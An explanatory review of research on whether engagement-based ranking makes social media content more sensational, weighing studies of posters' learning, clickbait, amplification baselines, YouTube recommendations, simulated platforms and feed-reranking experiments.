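Most research on feeds is about whether they change the people who read them. The 2020 experiment with chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram found no significant change in attitudes, and AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) reports a similar result from a newer experiment. Over three months, researchers showed more than 15,000 users of the two services about 70% less content from untrustworthy sources. This had no measurable effect on belief in false claims, trust in mainstream media or political polarisation, even among users who had previously seen the most misinformation.

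Clementson argues that research of this kind misses a second effect. He treats ranking as a selection environment, in which some messages reach many people and others reach few. People who post see which messages spread, and over time this changes which posts are available to read. This is the critics' fifth premise. If it is true, feeds could grow more sensational over the years even though using one feed rather than another for a few months doesn't change each reader's opinions.

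An experiment on 15,000 users could not detect whether ranking changes what people post, because nearly all the reactions posters get come from people outside the experiment, so their incentives stay the same. If ranking does change what people post, comparisons of ranked and chronological feeds would also understate its total effect, since both feeds would contain posts written with ranking in mind.

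Clementson's article is a commentary, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. That evidence is hard to collect because the mix of posts can change even if nobody learns to post differently. Suppose 50 people write calm posts and 50 write sensational ones, and each month 10% of the calm posters and 5% of the sensational ones stop posting. After a year, about 14 calm posters and 27 sensational ones remain. The sensational share has risen from half to about two-thirds, though nobody has changed how they write. To find out whether posters learn, researchers have to follow the same people over time.

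### Learning from likes and reposts

*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. About half of the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's 2018 confirmation hearings for the US Supreme Court. The others, who were less politically engaged, had tweeted about the forcible removal of a passenger from a United Airlines plane in 2017.

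The researchers trained a program on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognise moral outrage. A tweet counted if its author responded to a perceived moral wrong with feelings such as anger, disgust or contempt, and blamed someone or wanted to see them punished. For each user, they then compared the likes and reposts that outraged tweets received on one day with how much outrage the user expressed on the next day they tweeted. The comparison allowed for the user's number of followers, how much they tweeted, their outrage over the previous week and the reactions to their other tweets.

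When the reactions to a person's outrage doubled, they expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the next time. At that rate, 40 outraged tweets would become 41. The effect was smaller for people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked. The study may therefore underestimate how much people adapt over their whole time on Twitter.

People expressed more outrage after their outraged tweets had done better than their average for the past week. Doing worse than average had no consistent effect. The researchers suggest that people notice likes more easily than a lack of them. If so, someone could learn from a few popular outbursts to post more of them, even if many others were ignored.

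These results are correlations, which Brady and his co-authors say can't establish cause, so they ran two experiments on a simulated version of Twitter, with 120 people in each. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets from their supposed new network. For half of the groups, nine of the tweets expressed outrage, and for the others none did. Participants then chose between two political tweets to post, one that expressed outrage and one that was neutral, and saw how many likes their choice earned. They did this 30 times in a row.

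In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and participants in both groups chose them more often as the rounds went on. Those who had seen the outraged network favoured outraged tweets from the start, with odds of nearly five to one, and the likes changed their choices less than the other group's. In the second experiment, neutral tweets earned more likes in the neutral network, and participants there learned to choose them. The same kind of learning would therefore lead people to post more calmly if calm posts earned more reactions.

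The experiments show that people can work out what a network rewards and act on it. But the researchers gave participants an incentive to collect likes and offered them ready-made tweets to choose from. Many real users may care less about likes or find it harder to write outside their usual style. The research also measured outrage, not accuracy.

Neither the tweet analysis nor the experiments compared ranked feeds with chronological ones. Brady and colleagues argue that ranking matters because it determines how many people see a post, and so how many can react to it. People could learn the same lesson from their likes on a chronological feed, but ranking could make it much clearer. In the earlier example, where each reaction led to 40 more showings, a post with twice the reaction rate would get about six times as many reactions, compared with only twice as many if both posts had equal reach.

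The later Bluesky experiment doesn't test this idea, because it changed what participants saw, not who saw their posts. But eight weeks with an engagement-based feed did not change how they posted, which counts against the idea that seeing more outrage is enough to make people express more.

Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From likes to trusts*, extend the argument from outrage to accuracy. They write that users quickly learn that attention-grabbing posts earn positive feedback even when they are inaccurate. They propose adding feedback about trust, so that accurate posts also earn a reward, and report that this can reduce misinformation while keeping users engaged. Because this relies on users' judgement, and a partisan may sincerely trust a false post that flatters their side, the reward would work best where readers can tell which posts are accurate.

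### Clickbait at 37 German news outlets

News organisations employ social media editors who study reactions, so if ranking encourages clickbait, it should show up in their posts. Juliane Lischka and Marcel Garz looked for clickbait in everything that 37 German news outlets posted on Facebook and Twitter from January 2013 to June 2017. All were established print titles, 10 national and 27 regional.

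People judged 40,000 of the messages, and a program trained on their judgements estimated the probability that any message was clickbait. The definition included exaggeration and provocation as well as headlines that withhold part of the story, so it was broader than the strict sense of the word. The percentages in the table are averages of the program's estimates.

| | Facebook | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
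| Messages | 856,252 | 1,305,297 |
| Average clickbait share | 5.9% | 2.8% |
| Share at which reactions peaked | 21% | 6% |
| Trend over the period | From about 5% to a peak of about 7% in late 2016 | Roughly stable |

An outlet's likes and shares rose as it posted more clickbait, but fell once clickbait passed 21% of its posts on Facebook or 6% on Twitter. Readers may tire of headlines that disappoint them, or stop trusting the outlet. Vijaykumar found that a clickbait style hurts the credibility of accurate posts most, which suggests that a good newspaper has more to lose from using it.

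The study's main evidence against the critics comes from Twitter, which changed from a chronological feed to a ranked one during the period. It began testing ranking features in January 2015 and made ranking the default in March 2016. If ranking encouraged clickbait, the outlets' use of it should have grown faster after one of those dates, but it did not. Clickbait had been growing slightly in 2013 and 2014, when the feed was still chronological, and if anything it declined during the test phase.

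The outlets responded to reactions, but only in small steps. On Facebook, an extra 100,000 likes and shares for clickbait in one month was associated with a 1.4 percentage point increase in the proportion of clickbait the next month. Clickbait received an average of only 4,712 likes and shares a month, so doubling that would raise the proportion by less than a tenth of a percentage point. In a blog post on the study, the Media Management and Transformation Centre (2021) describes these adjustments as constant experimenting to find how much clickbait an audience will accept. It also compares the outlets to insects that follow one another's scent trails. On Facebook, outlets that used more clickbait than the typical outlet tended to cut back the next month, and those that used less tended to add some.

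Most of the outlets posted far less clickbait than the amount that drew the most reactions, so they could probably have gained reactions by posting more. Lischka and Garz see this as a sign that professional norms still restrain editors. The owner of an anonymous account has no such norms to follow and little reputation to protect, and can start again under another name when followers lose interest. The German results may therefore be weak evidence about the posters critics worry about most.

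The results have other limits. The data end about 15 months after Twitter made ranking the default, and before Facebook changed its ranking weights in 2018. In a survey the researchers cite, only 4% of German internet users got news from Twitter, so editors had little reason to adapt to its feed. Outlets could also have posted more outrageous stories without writing more clickbait headlines.

Facebook also changed its ranking twice during the period to reduce clickbait. The first change, in August 2014, relied on how long people read a story and how they interacted with it, and did not change the trend in the outlets' use of clickbait. For the second, in August 2016, people identified examples of clickbait and Facebook trained a program to find more. After that, the outlets' use of clickbait began to fall, though it stayed above its level before the first change. There was no comparison group,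 so something else may have caused the fall, but the result suggests that a platform can affect what people post by penalising a specific kind of content in its ranking.

### Emotional appeals in claims from social media

If posters adapt to social media, claims that start there should differ from claims that start elsewhere. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, using 214,505 claims that 236 organisations had fact-checked between January 2019 and April 2024. More than three-quarters of the claims were false or misleading, and about 30% came from social media. An AI model identified the persuasion tactics in each claim, and the researchers sorted the tactics into 13 groups.

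Emotional tactics were more common in claims from social media than in claims from other outlets. After adjusting for topic, language, date and the other tactics, the researchers found that a claim with an emotional appeal was 2.96 percentage points more likely to have come from social media than one without. The difference was 3.05 points for vivid imagery and 2.32 points for conspiracy theories, but only 0.68 points for appeals to fear. Claims from other outlets more often manipulated or hid information.

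These differences are real but very small. About 65% of all the claims used emotional appeals, so a gap of 2.96 points means roughly 67% of the claims from social media used them, compared with 64% of the others. All 13 groups of tactics together explained only 0.6% of the remaining variation in where claims came from. Emotional appeals are common in misinformation everywhere, so ranked feeds can't be the main reason people use them.

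Guo and colleagues point out that the pattern may reflect what people choose to post, what platforms amplify, or both. It also depends on which claims fact-checkers choose to check. If ranking spreads emotional claims further, fact-checkers will find more of them on social media even if people write the same posts as before. Comparing claims from before and after a platform introduced ranking would better test the fifth premise.

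### Payments for views

Some people earn money, as well as likes, from the attention their posts get. Corbeil and Ferentinos (2026), in *There is No Universal Election Integrity Playbook for Platforms*, list monetisation, the ways attention can become financial support, as one of five aspects of product design that matter for elections. They argue that such features shape incentives that can lead to harm, though the features are not harmful in themselves. Whether or not a post is true, a payment per view rewards it if people look at it, and a payment per reply would reward it even if the replies are objections.

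It might seem to follow that paying for views always makes content worse. Chujyo, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *An Attention Economy Model of Co-Evolution Between Content Quality and Audience Selectivity*, built a mathematical model in which it doesn't. The model has *m* posters and *n* readers. In each round:

1. Each poster makes one post, either a high-quality one, which costs effort, or a low-quality one, which costs nothing.
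2. Each reader looks at a fixed fraction of the posts, σ (the Greek letter sigma). Passive readers pick posts at random, while active readers pay a cost to search for the high-quality ones.
3. Posters earn the same amount, *r*, for every view, whatever the quality of the post.
4. Readers get a larger benefit from high-quality posts than from low-quality ones.

After each round, people tend to copy whoever is doing better. If *x* is the share of posters who make high-quality posts, it changes at the rate

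x(1 − x) × (earnings from high quality − earnings from low quality)

and the share of active readers, *y*, changes in the same way. Passive readers view both kinds of post equally often, so only active readers make effort worthwhile. When there are enough high-quality posts to fill an active reader's attention, the difference in a poster's earnings is

r × n × σ × y/x − cost of effort

If nobody searches, *y* is 0 and effort is a pure loss, however much the platform pays per view.

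Readers search for good posts only if the benefit outweighs the effort. Suppose there are 20 posts, 10 of them good, and each reader has time for 10. A reader who searches finds all 10 good posts, and one who doesn't finds 5 on average, so searching brings 5 more. This is the largest possible gain, because with fewer good posts there is less to find, and with more of them a reader who doesn't search still comes across plenty by chance. If a good post is worth 1 point more to a reader than a bad one, searching gains at most 5 points. If the effort of searching is equivalent to losing 10 points, readers stop searching, and posters then stop putting effort into their posts.

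The table shows where the model settles with 20 posters, 100 readers who each view half the posts, and an effort cost of 2. The first two rows use the researchers' examples, and the third applies their formulas to a much lower payment.

| Extra benefit of a good post | Cost of searching | Pay per view | Posters who make an effort | Readers who search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | None | None |
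| 3 | 2 | 1 | 93% | 4% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.03 | 75% | All |

In the second row, a few careful readers maintain the quality of what everyone sees. About four readers in 100 search, and each views 10 good posts. With about 19 good posts in total, each gets roughly two extra views, just enough to justify the effort of making it. If quality fell, more readers would find searching worthwhile, and good posts would again get enough views to justify the effort. But this correction works only if there are enough good posts and enough searching to start with. Collapse is always a possible outcome, so a feed that contains almost nothing good can stay that way even when conditions are favourable.

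Higher pay per view therefore supports quality only when some readers are selective. Chujyo and colleagues conclude that platforms should make good posts easier to recognise, for example through better search and labels, before improving the rewards for effort. They add that AI tools, which can produce large amounts of content quickly, may make good posts harder to find and push platforms closer to collapse.

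The model has no ranking algorithm, which matters for the critics' argument. It assumes that passive readers see high- and low-quality posts equally often, but an engagement-based feed may show them more of the sensational ones. If ranking gave each low-quality post ten more views than a high-quality one, the two extra views that a high-quality post gets from active readers would not make up the difference. Raising the pay per view would then widen the gap in earnings and make careful work even less attractive by comparison.

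The researchers also assume that everyone benefits more from high-quality posts, though they acknowledge that some people may enjoy sensational or partisan ones. Quality in the model depends on effort rather than accuracy, so an elaborate hoax could count as higher quality than a true one-line warning about lead in a school's water. The researchers have not yet tested the model against data on real posters and readers.

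Open Forum's *The fake news arms race* describes a model by Arash Amini and colleagues that treats news sources as players in a zero-sum game, where one source's gain is another's loss. Each source chooses between spreading facts and spreading fake information. False stories can attract readers quickly but may damage a source's credibility later. The players do not always choose their best option, but they are less likely to make a mistake the more it would harm them. Amini and his colleagues suggest helping people assess the credibility of what they read, which would reduce the gain from publishing falsehoods.

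## User preferences or platform design: how much each contributes

To judge how much platform design and users' own preferences each contribute to the sensational material in feeds, researchers have to estimate what people would have seen otherwise. They disagree about which alternative to compare feeds with.

### Choosing a baseline

Amplification is the extra reach that ranking gives a post compared with some baseline. Several proposed laws use the word, but according to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), a review of how ranking could serve goals other than engagement, many definitions of it mean no more than "shown". Under such a definition, any sensational post that anyone sees would count as amplified.

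A stricter definition of amplification divides sensational posts' share of the feed by their share of all available posts. By this measure, amplification can fall even when users see more sensational posts. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 available posts are sensational and that they fill 30% of a feed, so their amplification is 3. Accounts then publish 200 more sensational posts, which raises the sensational share of the supply to 25%. If the feed becomes 35% sensational, amplification falls to 1.4.

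Most studies of amplification use a chronological feed as the baseline. One review calls this plausible for Twitter, which began as a newest-first service, but finds no similarly natural baseline for YouTube, Netflix or Spotify, where hardly anyone would want a list of the latest uploads. Purely chronological feeds also favour recent posts and spam. The review therefore concludes that amplification is not a well-defined measure for most recommender systems.

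The choice of baseline can reverse which appears to contribute more, user preferences or platform design. The table uses invented numbers for one user whose ranked feed has 30 sensational posts in every 100.

| Baseline | Sensational posts per 100 | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| All available posts | 10 | 3.0 |
| Posts the user says they want | 15 | 2.0 |
| Newest posts from accounts the user follows | 24 | 1.25 |
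| Posts the user would look up without recommendations | 40 | 0.75 |

The same feed amplifies sensational posts by a factor of three or reduces them by a quarter, depending on what it is compared with. Some of the disagreement between studies comes from this choice of baseline. Researchers who blame ranking usually compare the ranked feed with a chronological one or with what users say they want, while the best-known evidence for blaming user preferences comes from comparing it with what users go on to watch by themselves.

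### Reach and reactions per view

Another way to separate users from platforms is to split engagement into two parts:

engagement = reach × reactions per view

In the simplest case, the platform determines a post's reach and users determine how often they react to it. Suppose a sensational post gets three times the reach of a calm one and twice as many reactions per view.

| Post | Views | Reactions per 100 views | Reactions |
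|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 10,000 | 2 | 200 |
| Sensational, with only the higher reaction rate | 10,000 | 4 | 400 |
| Sensational, with only the extra reach | 30,000 | 2 | 600 |
| Sensational, with both | 30,000 | 4 | 1,200 |

The higher reaction rate alone adds 200 reactions and the extra reach alone adds 400, but together they add 1,000. The remaining 400 occur only because the extra viewers also react at the higher rate, so there is no correct way to divide them between users and platform.

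User preferences and platform design also affect each other. In a ranked feed, users' tastes help sensational posts spread because the program gives extra reach to posts it expects to draw more reactions. But the company chose that rule, and under a different one the same tastes might give those posts no advantage. The platform also influences the reaction rate by choosing who sees a post, since a joke about a football club will do better among the club's supporters than among other users.

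Researchers can usefully ask how much would change if the platform altered its ranking rule while users stayed the same, or if users' tastes changed under the same rule. These questions are more useful than a statement such as "users are 60% responsible", which has no clear meaning. For links to unreliable outlets on X, the evidence points mostly to how often users react to the posts they see, because Mosleh and colleagues found a much weaker association between low quality and views than between low quality and engagement.

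### Evidence for users' preferences

The simplest argument that users' preferences contribute is that links to unreliable news also draw more reactions on platforms that don't rank posts. Mosleh and colleagues found that the association between low quality and engagement was particularly strong on Mastodon, and found a similar pattern in 8,599 channels on the messaging app Telegram. If ranking were the main cause, the association should be weaker on Mastodon than elsewhere. The researchers suggest that people may prefer novel, negative or moralising content.

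This is reasonable evidence that unreliable links can do better without help from a ranking program. It is weaker evidence on sensational posts, because the ratings describe outlets, not style. The data are also correlational. People may link to an unreliable site only when it has a dramatic story, and that story may draw the reactions regardless of the outlet.

Mastodon doesn't rank posts, but its design still affects what people see, because users can repost to people who don't follow the original author. The researchers had no view counts for Mastodon, so they couldn't tell how much of the extra engagement came from wider reach and how much from readers being more likely to engage with what they saw. News sites also publish the same articles everywhere, so a headline written to do well on Facebook can appear on Mastodon. The Mastodon result therefore shows that the gap can occur without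 ranking, but not how much ranking adds on other services.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to directly separate the effect of users' preferences from that of recommendations. They had records of the videos that a panel of 87,988 Americans watched on desktop computers between October 2021 and December 2022. They selected 125 viewing histories, deliberately including many with a lot of far-right videos because such viewers are rare.

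For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos in the same order, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The others followed YouTube's suggestions for 60 videos:

- one always played the top video in the sidebar;
- one picked at random from the first 30 videos in the sidebar;
- one picked at random from the first 15 on the homepage.

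The accounts that followed suggestions watched less partisan videos, on average, than the real person had. The difference was small for people who mostly watched centrist channels and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right ones. In another test, accounts switched from a far-right viewer's history to a moderate viewer's. Far-right suggestions had almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 moderate videos, although a few remained on the homepage after 90. The researchers concluded that people's viewing mostly reflects their preferences and that recommendations, if anything, moderate it.

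This is strong evidence against the popular idea that YouTube's suggestions draw ordinary viewers towards political extremes. It is less relevant to sensational content, because the researchers scored the political slant of channels, so an alarming video from a centrist channel would count as moderate. They also repeated the analysis with a popularity measure combining views, likes and comments, which is closer to what an engagement-based system rewards, and found no consistent effect in either direction.

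The method may also attribute some of YouTube's effects to users. The real people had been choosing from YouTube's suggestions for years, so what the researchers call their preferences includes any taste that earlier suggestions helped to form. An account that picks at random from 30 videos also doesn't behave like a person, who may pick the most tempting one. The result applies only to the period after 2019, when YouTube changed its recommendations. The company said the change reduced the time people spent watching "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50% to 70%. If so, some of the moderating effect the researchers observed is a result of platform design.

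Budak and colleagues collect other evidence that people who watch extreme material look for it. On YouTube, 41% of views of far-right videos came after the viewer followed a link from another site, and only 0.4% of recommendations led to videos from extremist channels. After the right-wing social network Parler went offline in January 2021, its users' overall consumption of fringe content did not noticeably fall, because they found it elsewhere. This evidence is about small groups with strong views, and may not apply to someone who pauses over an alarming post about a school's water without having looked for it.

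### Evidence for ranking

The main evidence that ranking contributes is the Bluesky experiment, in which the engagement-based feed showed more outrage than the chronological one. User preferences can't explain that difference, because the researchers assigned the feeds at random.

Milli and colleagues found that the Twitter users they surveyed wanted the political posts in the ranked feed less than those in the chronological one. This weakens the argument that ranking merely finds what people like. To maintain it, defenders of ranking have to argue that people's behaviour is a better guide to what they want than their survey answers.

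People may claim more high-minded tastes than they have, but *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* lists several reasons why their behaviour is also a poor guide to what they want. People act on impulse and biases, choose without knowing what else is available, and settle for less when they have come to expect less. A person who replies to every infuriating post might still choose a feed with fewer of them.

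Platforms already collect some evidence of what users say they value as well as what they click on. Facebook has asked users whether particular posts were "worth their time", and YouTube surveys viewers about earlier recommendations. Few people answer such surveys, so companies train models on the answers to predict what other users would say. A feed could then rank posts by predicted answers instead of predicted clicks. These predictions can be wrong, so companies have to keep checking them against real answers. "Giving users what they want" can therefore mean quite different feeds, depending on which measure the company chooses.

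The case that ranking promotes falsehood is weaker than the case that it promotes outrage, because in the 2020 experiment Facebook's ranked feed showed less content from untrustworthy sources than its chronological feed did. Results depend on which factors a company uses to score posts, so it is hard to generalise from one platform to another.

### Reposts, counts and follower networks

Some platform features remain when ranking is off. A repost button carries posts beyond their authors' followers, visible like counts show readers what other people liked, and accounts with many followers start with a large audience. If these features are enough to favour extreme posts, switching every feed to chronological order would help less than critics of ranking hope.

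Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, tested this idea on a simulated platform with 500 users, each played by an AI language model given a description of a person based on a large survey of American voters. At each step, one user could write a post about a news item, repost something or follow someone. The researchers ran each simulation five times, for 10,000 steps each time.

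In the basic version of the simulation, about 10% of users had 75% to 80% of all followers, and 10% of posts received 90% of reposts. Strongly partisan users had slightly more followers and reposts than others, with correlations of about 0.1. Users mostly followed people from their own party.

This platform had a simple recommendation algorithm, although Larooij and Törnberg present it as having none. Half of the ten posts in each timeline came from strangers, and the program favoured strangers' posts that already had many reposts. The version that showed strangers' posts in chronological order instead is the better test of a platform without a recommendation algorithm. The table compares that version with others, using averages over the five runs.

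| Version | Followers of the most-followed user | Reposts of the most-reposted post |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 203 | 243 |
| Strangers' posts in order of time | 56 | 57 |
| Strangers' least-reposted posts favoured | 132 | 121 |
| Strangers' posts scored for qualities such as empathy and reasoning | 168 | 180 |
| Counts of reposts and followers hidden | 190 | 169 |

Removing the ranking rule made attention much less concentrated. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has nearly everything, fell from 0.83 to 0.51 for followers and from 0.94 to 0.73 for reposts. But the most-followed user still had about eight times the average of 6.9 followers. In this simulation, then, ranking caused much of the concentration, but reposting and following produced a good deal of it even without ranking.

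Chronological order also strengthened the link between being partisan and being popular, perhaps because extreme posts stand out more among ordinary ones. Hiding the counts made little difference to who got attention, which is some evidence that the counts are not to blame. Scoring posts for empathy and reasoning weakened the link between partisanship and popularity the most, but it concentrated attention on a narrow set of posts.

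How far these results apply to real platforms depends on how closely simulated users resemble people. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, compared 13,835 simulated users with the participants of an earlier experiment that had added news to people's feeds. In both groups, a given amount of added news increased attention to news by a similar amount. The comparison is loose because the earlier experiment measured how much news people watched, while the simulation counted actions such as likes and reposts.

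Another result from the same simulation is harder to believe. News drew 7.6% of the simulated users' actions when two news posts appeared at random places in a feed of 40 posts, and 40.8% when the program moved those two posts to first and third place. People pay more attention to the top of a feed, but a language model receives the whole feed at once and may give too much weight to the beginning. Li and colleagues had no human data to check this result against. They also cite research in which simulated users varied less than people do, gave different results in repeated tests, and remained "recognizably unhuman".

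Larooij and Törnberg repeated their basic simulation with two other language models and saw the same patterns, so the result doesn't depend on one model. But all such models learn from human-written text, much of it about partisan quarrels, and they may reproduce partisan stereotypes. The simulation is good evidence that reposting and following can concentrate attention without ranking, but it isn't good evidence of how much they do so on Facebook or X. Attention can also concentrate on posts that aren't sensational, such as a calm post by a famous scientist.

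### Experiments that change the score

Researchers can test what ranking contributes by changing how posts are scored while the users stay the same. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* (SoMe is short for social media) describes a controlled experiment of this kind. The participants were Americans, half liberal and half conservative. First, 500 people upvoted, downvoted or ignored 72 short posts on six political and social topics. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs about those topics, read a feed of three posts on each topic, and stated their beliefs again.

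The researchers chose the three posts in one of five ways:

- **Random:** any posts.
- **Engagement-based:** the posts with the most reactions of any kind.
- **Personalised engagement-based:** the posts that the participant's own political side liked.
- **Bridging-based:** the posts that both liberals and conservatives liked.
- **Intelligence-based:** the posts that the researchers expected to make the group's beliefs more accurate.

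Suppose that 70 liberals upvote one post and 60 conservatives downvote it, while 45 people on each side upvote another. Engagement-based ranking puts the first post on top because it has 130 reactions and the second has 90. Bridging-based ranking reverses the order because no conservatives upvoted the first post.

The personalised engagement-based feed led to more polarised and less accurate beliefs than any other, yet participants rated its posts as more insightful. This suggests that a satisfying feed is not necessarily a good one. The bridging-based feed brought the two sides closer on only some topics, and the intelligence-based feed improved accuracy mainly on questions with a factual answer. *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026), from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which took part in the study, is more cautious than the university and describes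 the support for both alternatives as partial. Participants also read only three posts on a topic, which is very different from scrolling for months.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments on real X feeds, run without the company's cooperation. The participants were 1,256 Americans who supported one of the two main parties and saw at least some political posts. A browser extension used a language model to check their "For You" feeds for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for political violence. In one experiment, the extension moved posts with at least four of these signs down the feed. In the other, it added more such posts. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds kept their normal order. The study lasted ten days, and the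 extension changed nothing for the first three.

The table gives the differences from the control groups reported in an earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). The last three rows use 100-point scales.

| | Fewer hostile posts (727 people) | More hostile posts (529 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen | −91.2% | +23.1% |
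| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 points | −2.5 points |
| Anger while scrolling | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |
| Sadness while scrolling | −3.7 points | +4.4 points |

The changes in warmth are small, and the plausible range for each comes close to zero. The researchers compare their size to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between Americans' parties. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. Still, a week of reordering participants' feeds had consistent effects in both directions, and 74.2% of participants said they noticed no change in their experience of X.

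Hostile posts drew no more reactions than moderate political ones, although political posts overall drew more than others. A program that maximises reactions might therefore spread hostility only because it favours political posts. The earlier version of the paper reported no significant change in time on X, likes or reposts. According to ScienceBlog, however, people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, though they reacted at slightly higher rates to the posts they saw.

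In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X, from before the 2024 US election until after the presidential inauguration. A browser extension gave each person either the platforms' own rankings or one of five alternatives. Some ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, or if supporters of both parties would probably like them. Another added news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics.

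On average, the five alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party by 1.5 points out of 100. Ranking constructive posts higher made no clear difference on its own, but doing so while ranking insults and moral outrage lower reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations. Adding news reduced it by 0.044. The difference between the two constructive-post rankings was not statistically significant.

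Under the alternative rankings, the time people spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. These changes are very small, but the increase on X suggests that the company's own ranking was not the best at holding people's attention, and did not faithfully reflect their tastes either. Users reported slightly worse experiences overall, mainly with the rankings that added news or showed posts that contradicted political stereotypes. Their knowledge of the news did not improve.

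These experiments show that design can greatly change what people see, but its effects on what they feel and believe are mostly small. The experiments may underestimate the effects of changing a whole platform, because the extensions worked only on desktop browsers and people who post had no reason to adapt. None of the experiments measured sensational content as such. Hostile political posts are one variety of it, and nobody has run the same test on alarming health stories or exaggerated crime reports.

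### How much false content people see

If most people hardly ever see false posts, it matters less whether users or platforms are responsible for them. Budak and colleagues argue that average exposure is low and that much of the public alarm comes from large numbers quoted without context. For example, Facebook said that posts by a Russian influence operation reached up to 126 million Americans before the 2016 election, but these posts were 0.004% of what Americans saw in its news feed. Untrustworthy websites received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites around the same election. Fake news sites made up 0.1% of Americans' media consumption, including television.

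Exposure is also very uneven. During and just after the 2016 campaign, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites. On YouTube in the second half of 2020, 6.3% of users accounted for about 80% of exposure to extremist channels. Budak and colleagues add that engagement data make the problem look larger than it is. In one study, fake news sites received 7.0% of clicks on links shared publicly at least 100 times on Facebook, but 2.5% of clicks in representative data.

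These figures are good evidence that the typical feed is not full of lies, but much weaker evidence against the critics' argument about sensational posts. Budak and colleagues list "alarmist/sensational content" among the possible harms of social media, but say their article does not cover it. A feed could contain almost no falsehood and still be full of exaggeration, outrage and fear. Hostile political posts alone made up 10.6% of what Piccardi and colleagues' participants saw before the extension changed their feeds, though the researchers had chosen people who saw political posts.

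The figures on exposure to falsehoods are also uncertain. Most are based on lists of unreliable websites, so they miss posts without links, which make up nearly everything people see on Facebook. Budak and colleagues acknowledge that such lists can overstate exposure, because unreliable sites also publish true stories, and that fact-checkers' limited coverage can lead researchers to understate it.

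A small share of false posts can also matter when people see many posts. If 1% of the posts a person sees are false and they see 100 posts a day, they will see 365 false posts in a year. Budak and colleagues think most people forget such posts quickly, and that the greater danger is to the small group who see them constantly. They partly concede the critics' point here, because a low average could then hide serious harm. They recommend holding platforms accountable for exposure within that group.

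Recommendations respond to what people do, and people respond to recommendations, so it is hard to measure audience demand separately from the effects of platform design. The growth of social media might also lead news organisations to publish more sensational stories, in which case ranking would affect what people see outside social media as well.

Their evidence also comes mostly from the United States and Western Europe, where platforms do the most checking. In 2020, Facebook spent 3.2 million hours finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content, but only 13% of that time went to countries outside the United States. Budak and colleagues therefore expect false and extremist content to make up more of what people see in the rest of the world.
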